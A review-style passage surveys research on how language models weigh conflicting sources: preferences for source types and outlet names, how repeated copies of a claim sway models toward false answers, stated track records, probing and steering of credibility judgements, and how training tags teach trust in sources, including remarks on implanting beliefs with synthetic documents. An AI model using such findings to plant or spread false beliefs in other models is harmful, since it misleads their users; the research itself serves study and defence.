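Researchers can rarely control what each source in a training corpus says or what a model learns about that source, but they can control both by putting conflicting claims in a prompt. As in the earlier example with three sources, a model that weighs such claims well should favor sources with good track records and give less weight to copied claims. It should also give strong evidence from an obscure source more weight than weak evidence from a famous one. Most models prefer some sources to others, but the preference often depends on the source's type or name, and repeating a claim can reverse it.

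### Early work on conflicting web pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagree on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models one passage for "Yes" and one for "No" and recorded which passage the model's answer agreed with. Adding scientific references to a passage or making its tone more neutral either made no difference or made the passage less convincing. Adding a sentence saying that the passage was about the question made it much more convincing.

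The experiment used models that are now old, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. Its prompts left out the pages' web addresses, so it tested how models respond to signs of strong evidence within a text. It did not test whether models consider a source's track record or whether one source copied another.

### Which types of source models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied the effect of the source itself, using 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They made 7,440 pairs of tables describing invented people, buildings, companies and other things. The two tables in each pair were equally plausible but contradicted each other on one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. The models could not rely on what they already knew, because neither the subjects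 nor the sources existed.

The researchers measured preference as the change in an answer's probability when the prompt names the sources. Suppose a model gives one answer a 55% probability without sources, and 70% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the other answer. The preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, because models also tend to favour a particular position.

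All 13 models preferred a claim with any named source to one marked as having no source. Overall, they preferred government sources most, then newspapers, then private persons and social media users. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers. Personal details had weak effects. Most models slightly preferred people with academic titles, women and older people.

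When asked directly which source was more credible, models usually stated a stronger preference than their answers showed. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significant in the opposite direction, so asking a model which source is more credible does not reliably predict which one it will follow.

None of these labels shows how often a source has been right, so the experiment tests reputation rather than track record. Some of the preferences may still be sensible. The invented agencies suited their subjects, such as a civil registry for details about a person, and a registry's record of a date of birth should be more reliable than a stranger's claim. Circulation and follower counts are weaker reasons to trust a source, since they measure how many people read it.

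### What repetition does

Schuster and colleagues then gave a government agency's claim more opposition from social media, in three ways:

- Two users each posted the same table. This moved the models' preference by 33.9 points on average.
- One user's table appeared twice, which moved it by 30.0 points.
- One table named two users in its heading, which moved it by 6.2 points.

In the first two cases, every model switched its preference from the agency to social media. The effect was almost the same whether the second copy of the text came from another user, which might be new evidence, or from the same user, which is not. When a second user gave support without repeating the text, models mostly kept their original preference, so they were responding mainly to the repeated text.

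Telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Finetuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it was not. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when government and social media sources disagreed. It also worked for types of source absent from the training examples. However, the training keeps the model's original ranking of sources, even if that ranking was poor.

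Copying is common in real news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. They also showed four models reports from invented outlets, then asked whether claims about invented people were true. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one wire story | Three reports in different words |
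|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since they had only the reports to go on. Accepting a claim because of copied reports is therefore a sign of bad weighing, but accepting a false claim is not in itself. Llama and phi4 were swayed by copies even with the note that the reports had a single source. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was within the noise.

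Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note, accepting none of the claims. Since the copies add no evidence, it should have accepted about 64%, as it did with one report. The gap was smaller when the model could also answer "Unsure", because it then accepted 11% of claims with one report and still none with the note.

The effect of repetition also depends on the task. Llama 3.2 3B accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet, but in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues it favoured a table that one user had posted twice. Prior knowledge also limits the effect. Three copies of a false claim persuaded phi4 and the two Gemini models in only 16% to 31% of cases when the claim contradicted a fact that the models were likely to know. This may be why duplicating a search result left the overall accuracy of answers unchanged in another experiment, reported in *How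 retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026).

### When the name outweighs the content

Models know the names of real sources from pretraining. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani et al., 2026) tested twelve models on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that pairs coverage from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The models had to pick the article with the best journalistic standards. Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially. When the researchers swapped the names between articles, the choices shifted with the names, and articles from right-leaning outlets were picked more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

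Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets and judge only the article had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference. Khan and colleagues had more success when they told a model what to look for. In a separate shopping task, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48%.

Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger source preferences. Among other things, they measured how much a model's preference rates vary between news outlets when the stories have the same meaning. The standard deviation was 21.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 7.6 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. But the larger model had the lower figure in two other pairs, GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano (18.1 and 21.0) and Mistral's 12-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models (10.3 and 16.9). The trend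 is clearest when the smaller model is very small.

Fox News often appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in pretraining text but ranks low, while CNN and the BBC appear near it less often and rank high, so the frequency of that pairing alone doesn't explain the preferences. But these counts don't separate praise from criticism, so a model could still have learned its ranking from what people write about each outlet.

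The AllSides test has no correct choice, so it shows that names influence models but not that they lead to worse decisions. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, addressed this by having twelve models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers that met a user's requirements. Another model, which could not see the sources, judged which requirements each result met. The researchers then compared pairs of results in which one met one requirement fewer than the other, and the agent chose only one of the two. If the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from a disfavoured site, agents chose the worse one 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, they did so 2% of the time, and with two neutral sites 19%. (These are medians across models and domains.)

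This is the most direct test of whether strong evidence can outweigh a less trusted source name, and the agents usually failed it. Hiding the names and web addresses moved the average preference score by only about 6 points each for preferred and disfavoured sites, so other differences between the results must also matter. A separate test kept the text fixed and swapped only the source labels. Every model chose the same item more often under a preferred label, by 2.5 to 64.7 points depending on the model and domain.

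Such a preference can begin as a reasonable inference from experience. Song and colleagues trained three models to choose between products from shops with invented names. If one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose it 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. If it had the better product in only 20% of pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. Using a shop's record to break a tie does no harm, but the same habit is harmful when it leads a model to pick a product it can see is worse.

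### How models rate news outlets

Models can also rate outlets directly. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave models only the web address of a news site and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1. The 2025 revision covers 7,523 sites and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. It compares the models' scores with combined ratings from experts such as professional fact-checkers.

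The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.79 between models and 0.50 between models and experts. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise what their training text says about each outlet, and agree because much of that text is the same. If so, agreement between models is poor evidence that a rating is correct, because the models are largely repeating the same sources.

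Only 41% of the sites got a score from all nine models. Within each company's range, larger models more often responded that a site was unfamiliar, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, aldf.com, with that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. By default, seven models favoured left-leaning outlets relative to the experts, and telling a model that it was a Republican or a Democrat shifted its ratings towards that side.

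The audit comes closer to testing knowledge of track records than the experiments with invented sources do, but the experts' ratings are also judgements. They don't record what share of an outlet's claims turned out to be true.

### Stated track records

One direct test is to tell a model how often a source has been right. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source's wrong answer more often when they were told the source had been more accurate in the past. Models should follow a more accurate source more often, and *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) measured whether the increase was large enough.

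The test used questions with four options and a source that names the correct one with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. The source's hint should multiply the odds of the option it names by

r / ((1 − r) / 3) = 3r / (1 − r)

A hint from a source that is right 95% of the time should multiply the odds of the option it names by 57. If the source is right 5% of the time, the factor is about 0.16, so the hint counts against the option. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore make the odds 361 times as high. The average change corresponded to a factor of 4.3 in a Qwen model and 1.5 in a Gemma model, so both distinguished far too little between a very good source and a very bad one.

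*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used one set of scenarios to test how track records, copied reports and the strength of evidence affect which source a model follows. In these scenarios, two sources disagree, and the prompt describes how often each has been right before. The researchers swapped the two track records and measured how far the model's choices shifted towards the source that now had the better record. They also varied whether reports came from independent observations and how clearly the evidence identified its subject. In separate prompts, they asked the model which source had the better record.

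| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of independence (points) | Effect of clearer evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 8.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

All five models could tell which source had the better record, but Qwen3.8-27B ignored the record when choosing, while GPT-6 Sol always followed it. GPT-5.4 responded far more to independence. GPT-6 Sol was right to follow the better record when everything else was equal. It may also take copying into account despite its low score for independence, because if the record settles every choice, a smaller weight on independence can't change the outcome. The scenarios also don't specify how much better the evidence must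 be to outweigh a worse record, so they can show what influences a model but not whether it gives each factor the right weight.

Zhang and colleagues also gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models an explicit principle for weighing evidence. This raised the effect of swapping records by 39 and 47 points compared with giving them a structured summary of the same evidence. The models had the information they needed in both cases, but used much more of it when given the principle.

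## Is a source's reliability encoded separately from what the source says?

To weigh sources as in the three-source example, a model needs an estimate of how far to trust each source, separate from what that source claims. Zhang and colleagues found that models could nearly always identify the source with the better record, even when they ignored it in their choices. Researchers have found activations that vary with the reputation of news outlets and influence credibility judgements, but they have not yet shown that models encode how often an outlet's claims are true.

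### One article under eight mastheads

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) studied vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Liao and Cao made screenshots of six neutral news articles, on subjects such as railways and vaccine storage, with the name of one of eight real outlets at the top. They asked the model whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and measured the log-odds of its answer, the natural logarithm of P(Yes) / P(No), which is 0 when the two answers are equally likely.

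In the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average ranged from +6.32 for the New York Times to −4.59 for the National Enquirer, a span of 10.91. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, the probability of "Yes" is 99.8% under the New York Times masthead and 1% under the National Enquirer's. Showing the outlet's logo without its name still gave a span of 7.08.

Qwen's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses outlets' factual reporting. With only eight outlets, this figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 1.00). Most of the agreement comes from separating four quality outlets (the New York Times, Reuters, the Guardian and the BBC) from four tabloids. A model that separated the two groups but ordered the outlets within each at random would have an average correlation of 0.76. Qwen ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror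 and the Mirror above the Sun, the reverse of the website's order.

The quality outlets also always had a broadsheet layout, and the tabloids a tabloid one. Without any masthead, this difference in layout changed the log-odds by about 1 point, so it can explain only a small part of the 5.79-point gap between the two groups.

### Where the judgement forms

Liao and Cao first trained a probe to separate the quality outlets from the tabloids. It was 100% accurate at every layer, including the first, which is suspicious because that layer has done very little processing. With only eight names, a probe can memorise each name's group. Control probes trained on random labels still averaged 64% accuracy, which confirmed the problem.

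They therefore trained a second probe to predict the model's log-odds, and tested it each time on an outlet left out of its training, so that remembering names could not help. It worked best at layer 19 of 28, where it explained 79% of the variation. But the probe read the last position of the prompt, after the question about credibility, where the activations must contain the model's answer by the final layer. The result shows the depth at which the judgement becomes readable, but not whether the model assesses an outlet when nobody asks about it.

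Activation patching gave a similar location. The researchers ran the model on an article with the National Enquirer's masthead and replaced the activations at the last position with those from the same article under the Daily Mail's. They measured how far the answer moved:

transfer = (patched score − Enquirer score) / (Daily Mail score − Enquirer score)

The transfer was at most 0.05 up to layer 18. It rose to 0.37 at layer 19, 0.54 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 21, and reached 1 at the last layer. Information about the outlet therefore reaches the answer position mainly in layers 19 to 21. Earlier layers may already encode credibility at the masthead position, but that position was not patched in this test. In InternVL3-8B, which is from another model family, the effect also appeared about two thirds of the way through the layers.

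### The outlet and the evidence

To compare the outlet's influence with the article's, Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. The well-sourced version cited named people and public records, and the poorly sourced one relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. They showed both under every masthead and asked two separate questions.

| Outlets | Credible source? Well-sourced article | Credible source? Poorly sourced article | Cites specific sources? Well-sourced article | Cites specific sources? Poorly sourced article |
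|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | +4.87 | +1.58 | +2.17 | −7.27 |
| Tabloid | −1.00 | −4.21 | +2.40 | −6.99 |

On the first question, changing the outlet moved the answer by about 5.8 points and changing the sourcing moved it by about 3.3, so the outlet had 1.79 times the effect (confidence interval 1.41 to 2.36). On the second question, the outlet made almost no difference, so the model can assess an article's sourcing regardless of who published it.

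Information about the outlet and the sourcing seems to merge in the credibility judgement. Patching transferred their effects about equally well in layers 19 to 21 (0.76 for the outlet and 0.75 for the sourcing), which suggests that both feed into a single score.

Liao and Cao describe this as the outlet overriding the evidence. However, they ask whether the *source* is credible, and one poorly sourced article should lower a reader's trust in Reuters only slightly, so giving the outlet more weight is not necessarily a mistake. Asking whether the article's claims are true would be a clearer test.

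The researchers also steered the model, using a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was active for tabloids and adding it to the activations for quality outlets. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44, and kept 75% of the effect of the article's sourcing. The feature also lowered the scores of reputable outlets not used to choose it, such as the Associated Press, at 61% of the original strength. The feature clearly influences the answer, but the narrower gap is weak evidence that it is specific to outlets. The researchers steered only the quality outlets, so anything that made "No" more likely would have narrowed the gap.

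An instruction to weigh only the evidence in the article worked better, cutting the gap by 89%, though similar instructions had little effect in the news experiment by Khan and colleagues. The outlet's name outweighed the sourcing in five of seven models, with ratios from 0.44 to 3.44 across all seven. The probing and steering results come mainly from one model, and all the results on named outlets come from tests of very few outlets.

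### How much evidence a belief is worth

Reliability should affect how firmly a model holds a claim as well as whether it accepts it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, therefore separate the content of a belief from its weight. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. If the next toss is heads, the first person should move to 60% and the second only to 51%. (This assumes that all biases of the coin were equally likely at the outset.)

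The researchers gave a model some evidence about a coin, added m new tosses and asked for an estimate. They then fitted the formula

estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

The weight of the old belief, in tosses, is m × a / S. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, m is 16, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64.

Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave 64 coin tosses written out in full the weight of 20 to 53 tosses. When a sentence gave the same evidence as a count of heads and tails, the weight ranged from 9 to 151 tosses. Larger models came no closer to 64. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses, and the weight was 58 to 67 in either form.

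Li and colleagues also told models that a source had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time on earlier tasks, and that it now reported a certain probability of heads. An ideal observer needs a theory of what happens when the source is wrong. The paper assumes that the report is then uninformative, so a report of s from a source with accuracy r gives

estimate = r × s + (1 − r) / 2

If the source reports a 75% chance of heads, the estimate should be 74% with the better source and 64% with the worse one. Later evidence can outweigh a report from either source. If sixteen tosses then produce only four heads, the probability that the report was right falls to about 1% even for the better source.

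The slope in the table below is how far the estimate moved for each point of change in the reported probability. The share kept is how much of this influence remained after sixteen new tosses.

| Model | Slope, 95% source | Slope, 55% source | Share kept, 95% source | Share kept, 55% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 0.95 | 0.55 | depends on the tosses | depends on the tosses |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
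| Gemma-3-27B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.88 | 0.74 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

Only Qwen3-32B both discounted the less accurate source's report at the start and abandoned it more readily, though the discount was much too small. Gemma-3-27B repeated both sources' reports without discounting either, and differed only in how long it kept each one. Judged by its first answer alone, Gemma would have seemed to ignore the source's accuracy.

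The researchers also tried to increase the weight a model gives a short record by changing its activations. They took the average difference between activations for records of 64 and 8 tosses and added it to a model that had read only 8. In Llama-3.1-8B, the short record still counted as only 3 to 5 tosses, compared with 17 for a real 64-toss record. Li and colleagues propose that models store an answer but not how much evidence supports it, and work out the weight again from the text each time. If so, a model couldn't weigh a claim it learned in training this way, because it would have no text to reread. Their experiments tested only evidence in the prompt.

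### Strong and weak evidence in medicine

Medical guidelines grade claims by the strength of their support, which ranges from several large trials to expert opinion. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested whether 22 open models encode these grades. The claims came from public guidelines, trial databases and a list of medical practices that later trials overturned.

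Probes for the four grades had a median AUROC of 0.72. Their median accuracy was 47%, compared with 22%, slightly worse than guessing, when the models had to state the grade themselves. This comparison makes the probes look better than they were, because 49% of the test claims were graded "low" and always answering "low" would have beaten the median probe. Rank correlation with the true grades is more informative. It was 0.34 for the probes' scores and −0.03 for the stated grades, so the activations contained information about the grades that the answers lacked.

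However, that grading came largely from the wording. A classifier that saw only the words and letter sequences of each claim had an AUROC of 0.79, and adding activations did not improve it for any model. Probes trained on two grading systems scored 0.52 on a third, close to chance. Nearly all claims with very weak support came from one database of trial reports, so a probe could do well by recognising that database's phrasing. Within a single source, the median AUROC was 0.60.

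Tayebi Arasteh also balanced the data so that grade and truth were unrelated. A direction fitted to the grades then predicted truth no better than chance. But nearly all the weakly supported claims in this set came from one collection and the strongly supported ones came from others, so the direction may have separated collections rather than strengths of evidence. Steering along the grade direction changed the models' stated certainty no more than steering along random directions did.

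### Why a model may fail to report what it encodes

A gap between a model's activations and its answers can arise at the step that turns activations into answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied this step in six open base models and their post-trained versions, using two judgements.

One judgement was about origin, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, and so did simple word counts. The models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average, equivalent to a fall in AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41. The other judgement was whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes scored at or near the maximum in every model, but several base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected this.

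Laubrock then finetuned a base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a human or an AI wrote a news text. The added judgements improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages they made it rank human and AI texts in reverse. The probe results at the positions of the text itself changed very little. A small amount of training can therefore change how a model reports a property while leaving the encoding mostly intact, and the change may make its reports less accurate on other kinds of text.

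So a model that answers "How reliable is this source?" poorly may still have an estimate of the source's reliability. Post-training could also make the model's answers about sources better or worse without changing much of what it has learned about them.

### Do facts keep a mark of their origin?

A masthead in the prompt identifies a text's source, but when a model answers from what it learned in training, the prompt names no source. The model can then take a claim's source into account only if training left some trace of that source. The nearest evidence is about when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, replacing their names with random strings so that the model could not recognise them. They split the people into six groups and trained the model on one group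 at a time.

When the researchers averaged the activations for each group, the six averages lay along a line in the order of training. A probe told the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, including for people absent from the probe's training data. In a version with two groups, they finetuned the model to say which group a name came from, and it was right 80% of the time for names left out of that finetuning. After 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together, the probe was still 63% accurate.

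The mark is an imperfect record of time. Training again on an old group moved that group to the "most recent" end, and training longer on a group moved it further in the same direction. Simple differences in the model's confidence or in the size of its activations did not explain the effect.

A mark of when the model learned something would identify its source only if the model had trained on that source's documents together. Pretraining usually mixes documents from many sources, and when Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the groups of training data from the start, probes performed at chance. In a related test, closer to the question of where a particular fact came from, every person appeared in both of two training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes could identify the stage of a specific question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed this signal completely.

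A trace of recent training could matter more for implanted beliefs, because synthetic documents are added late in training and all at once. It may be one of the signs of synthetic documents that sometimes helped Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe. A model that used this trace to discount recent claims would be harder to implant with falsehoods, but also harder to correct.

### Reputation or track record

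A model can learn that an outlet is reliable from what other people write about it, which is its reputation, or from how well its claims agree with what the model has learned elsewhere, which is closer to a track record. For a well-known outlet like Reuters, both should lead to the same conclusion, so a probe trained on such outlets can't show which of the two the model encodes. The ratings used to check the probe are also people's judgements. The scores that Liao and Cao measured may therefore be another case of corpus agreement, about outlets instead of facts.

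Comparing the effects of popularity and reliability offers a partial test, because a widely read outlet isn't necessarily accurate. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) chose 132 news sites so that popular and obscure ones were equally common among the reliable and the unreliable. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what share of Americans held a certain view in 1973, then told them that one of the sites gave a different answer and asked again. The size of the change depended only weakly on the site's popularity or reliability, but about twice as much on popularity. Larger and newer models were no better at favouring reliable sites. One would expect these results if much of a model's trust in an outlet came from how often the outlet appears in text, though here too the reliability scores combine expert ratings.

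To study a source that has a track record but no reputation, researchers have to invent one. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) described two villagers who forecast a river's level each week. The prompt listed twenty forecasts by each villager, with the outcomes. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10 times. All six models gave the better forecaster's new forecasts more credence, by 16 to 41 percentage points. Taking the records at face value would justify a gap of 40 points.

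Five of the six models also extended this trust to other subjects, such as whether goat pens had caused a summer fever, with gaps of 18 to 30 points. The record made little difference when the villagers blamed spirits, with gaps of at most 6 points, partly because the models already gave such claims almost no credence. In a version of the village where spirits exist, the difference between natural and spiritual claims persisted in four of the five models and disappeared in the other. All six models gave the better forecaster's natural explanations less weight if that villager said the forecasts came from a river spirit, even though the record was the same.

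These models therefore estimate a source's reliability from its track record in the prompt, and adjust the estimate for the subject and for how the source seems to have got its information. The results cover only the models' answers, so they don't show whether the estimate has a separate direction in the activations. To test that, a probe would have to distinguish between invented sources with the same reputation but different track records. Testing it for track records that a model learns only in training would require putting the invented sources in the training text.

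## Do models learn more from sources marked as reliable?

A source can build a track record in the training text if other documents confirm or contradict its claims. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) created two such sources and found that a model learned more from the one with the better record. Slocum and colleagues' finetuning experiments seem to conflict with this, because a notice that a document was false rarely stopped the model from believing it. The most likely reason for the difference is that the sources' records helped the model predict other training text, while the notices did not.

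### Two invented sources

The experiment, first published in 2023, used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia and facts about 4,000 famous people. It included six questions about each person, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers replaced the names with random strings, called aliases, so that the model could not just recall the answers. They also wrote *definitions* that linked an alias to a real name. Each definition started with a tag, a string of six random characters that stood for the source.

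One definition might be "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which means that xyz is Cleopatra according to the source "qwerty". A separate training document contains a question about what xyz did and the answer "Queen", which fits the definition. Every definition tagged "qwerty" in the first stage of training fits its answers. Definitions with the other tag, "zxcvbn" in the table below, never do.

| Stage and tag | Definition | Other training text about the alias |
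|---|---|---|
| 1, reliable | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | xyz was a queen |
| 1, unreliable | zxcvbn abc Socrates | abc lived in the UK |
| 2, reliable | qwerty bgn Darwin | None |
| 2, unreliable | zxcvbn qwe Curie | None |

The first stage covered 1,000 people per tag, plus control groups. The second stage contained only definitions, for 320 new people per tag, and the researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. If the model had *internalised* the last definition, meaning that it treated the content as true when answering later questions, it would answer that qwe was a scientist.

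The model internalised definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable one. The gap was small on the six ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. These results are averages over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well during training, so the gap came from how much it used them afterwards.

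Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*. The second stage contained no questions, so using the tags could not reduce the model's loss there. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text, although nobody had designed the training to do this.

### What changes the size of the effect

Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. The researchers expected this, because a model can use a definition only if it has already learned something about the person. The effect also appeared in Llama-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, and with questions about films and books. A small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak version of the effect, so pretraining isn't essential.

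The effect of the tags also depended on their accuracy, which the researchers varied by giving some wrong definitions the reliable tag and an equal share of correct ones the unreliable tag. When the tags were no better than chance, the model ignored them and internalised definitions according to whether they fitted the answers. As the tags became more accurate, the difference in how much the model internalised from each grew. At 95% accuracy, it internalised wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training text included answers that showed which were wrong. A source's good record can thus outweigh direct evidence about a particular claim during training, as a familiar site's name did for Song and colleagues' shopping agents.

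Word order mattered a lot. On direct questions about names, the tags made a difference only when the person's name came last, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" or "xyz qwerty Cleopatra". Orders with the alias after the name failed almost completely, which fits the *reversal curse*, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model that processes text from left to right can't use a tag at the end to predict a name that came before it, and with the tag there, the tags had no effect on the name questions and a weak effect on the ordinary ones.

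Li and colleagues saw something similar in *Formality is Favored*, where one group of invented newspapers agreed with other text more often than a second group did. The model's activations came to separate the two groups when the newspaper's name was at the start of each biography, but not when it was at the end.

The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen before. For reasons that remain unexplained, the model did better on direct questions about names with these definitions than with those that had the *reliable* tag. When the researchers combined the two stages into one, it did better with the *reliable* tag. In the main experiment, then, the model learned more from definitions whose tag had a good record than from those whose tag had a bad one, but there is no evidence that it learned more from them than from definitions whose tag had no record.

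### Two possible mechanisms

The first explanation is *gradient alignment*. For each training example, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would increase the loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. After a small step of size η on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

change in question loss ≈ −η × (gradient of definition · gradient of question)

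If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to repeat the definition without getting better at answering the question. The hypothesis is that the first stage leaves these gradients better aligned for the reliable tag.

The researchers measured this before the second stage, on definitions the model had not yet seen. The gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. The cause of the alignment is less clear. Training on small random batches is thought to favour parameters for which different examples have similar gradients, and the effect weakened as batches grew. It almost disappeared with batches of about 16,000 examples, but the models also became worse at the task overall, so the batch size test doesn't establish the cause.

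In the second explanation, *selective retrieval*, the model may store definitions from the two sources in slightly different ways and learn to look up only the reliable ones when it answers questions. It would store new definitions with the reliable tag in the same way as earlier reliable ones, so it would look up the new ones too.

To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations while it answered a question about an alias. The probe could not predict which tag the alias's definition had carried, or even whether there had been a definition, though it succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definitions. The model is therefore unlikely to check a claim's source when it answers. The tag may instead affect how strongly the model learns the claim, without leaving a record of the source that a probe can detect. If so, a probe could fail to find source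 reliability even in a model that had used it throughout training.

A third interpretation is that the model learns to read the tags as something like "this is true" and "this is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly describes the result as an inference to the best explanation, in which the model treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis that explains the answers it has seen. This explanation fits the first stage well, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't think it would have predicted the second, when the loss didn't reward the model for applying what it had inferred.

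Another experiment used tags whose meaning the model already knew. It skipped the first stage and replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not". Direct questions about names showed that the model had learned the "is" statements better, but questions about facts, such as the country where the person lived, did not. "Is not" had only a partial effect without earlier training that made it useful.

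### When sources conflict

In the second stage of that experiment, each alias had only one definition. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested what happens when two sources contradict each other. In the finetuning text, two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different descriptions of each of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included unsourced descriptions that matched one outlet or the other. After finetuning, the original GPT-3 had to recall what the remaining 20 chatbots did.

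| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers for the other chatbots that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

At 75% reliability, a model that copied the proportions would have followed TechNews three times in four. GPT-3 followed it almost every time, which is the best policy when nothing else separates the claims. The result in the last row is higher than expected, since it should be close to 50%, so the model may have had a slight bias towards TechNews from the start. The model only had to recall descriptions, and early attempts to make it act on them were inconclusive.

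Pretrained models already respond to some features of a text that often go with reliability. Li and colleagues invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of five details, such as a birth date and an employer, with each set written in a different style. After finetuning on both sets, Llama-2-7B favoured details in newspaper style over social media style in 61% of comparisons, and scientific style over novel style in 62%. It favoured correct spelling over poor spelling in 60%. It showed no preference between the two formal styles or between the two informal ones.

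The preference for formal text persisted when the test sentences were written like a novel, so matching their style does not fully explain it. It also grew with model size. Even without conflicts, the model learned faster from formal biographies. But the preference varied widely in strength between models. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media in 77% of comparisons, and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek did so in 57%.

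Li and colleagues attribute models' preference for formal text to its agreement with the rest of the pretraining corpus. Their finetuning experiments support this explanation: a model could learn to favour newspapers based on whether their volume number was above or below 1,000, if that number indicated agreement with other text. They did not vary the pretraining corpus, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

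In all three studies, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with other training text, so models would probably learn more from inaccurate sources where most of that text is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories could mislead models in this way.

### Warnings that a document is false

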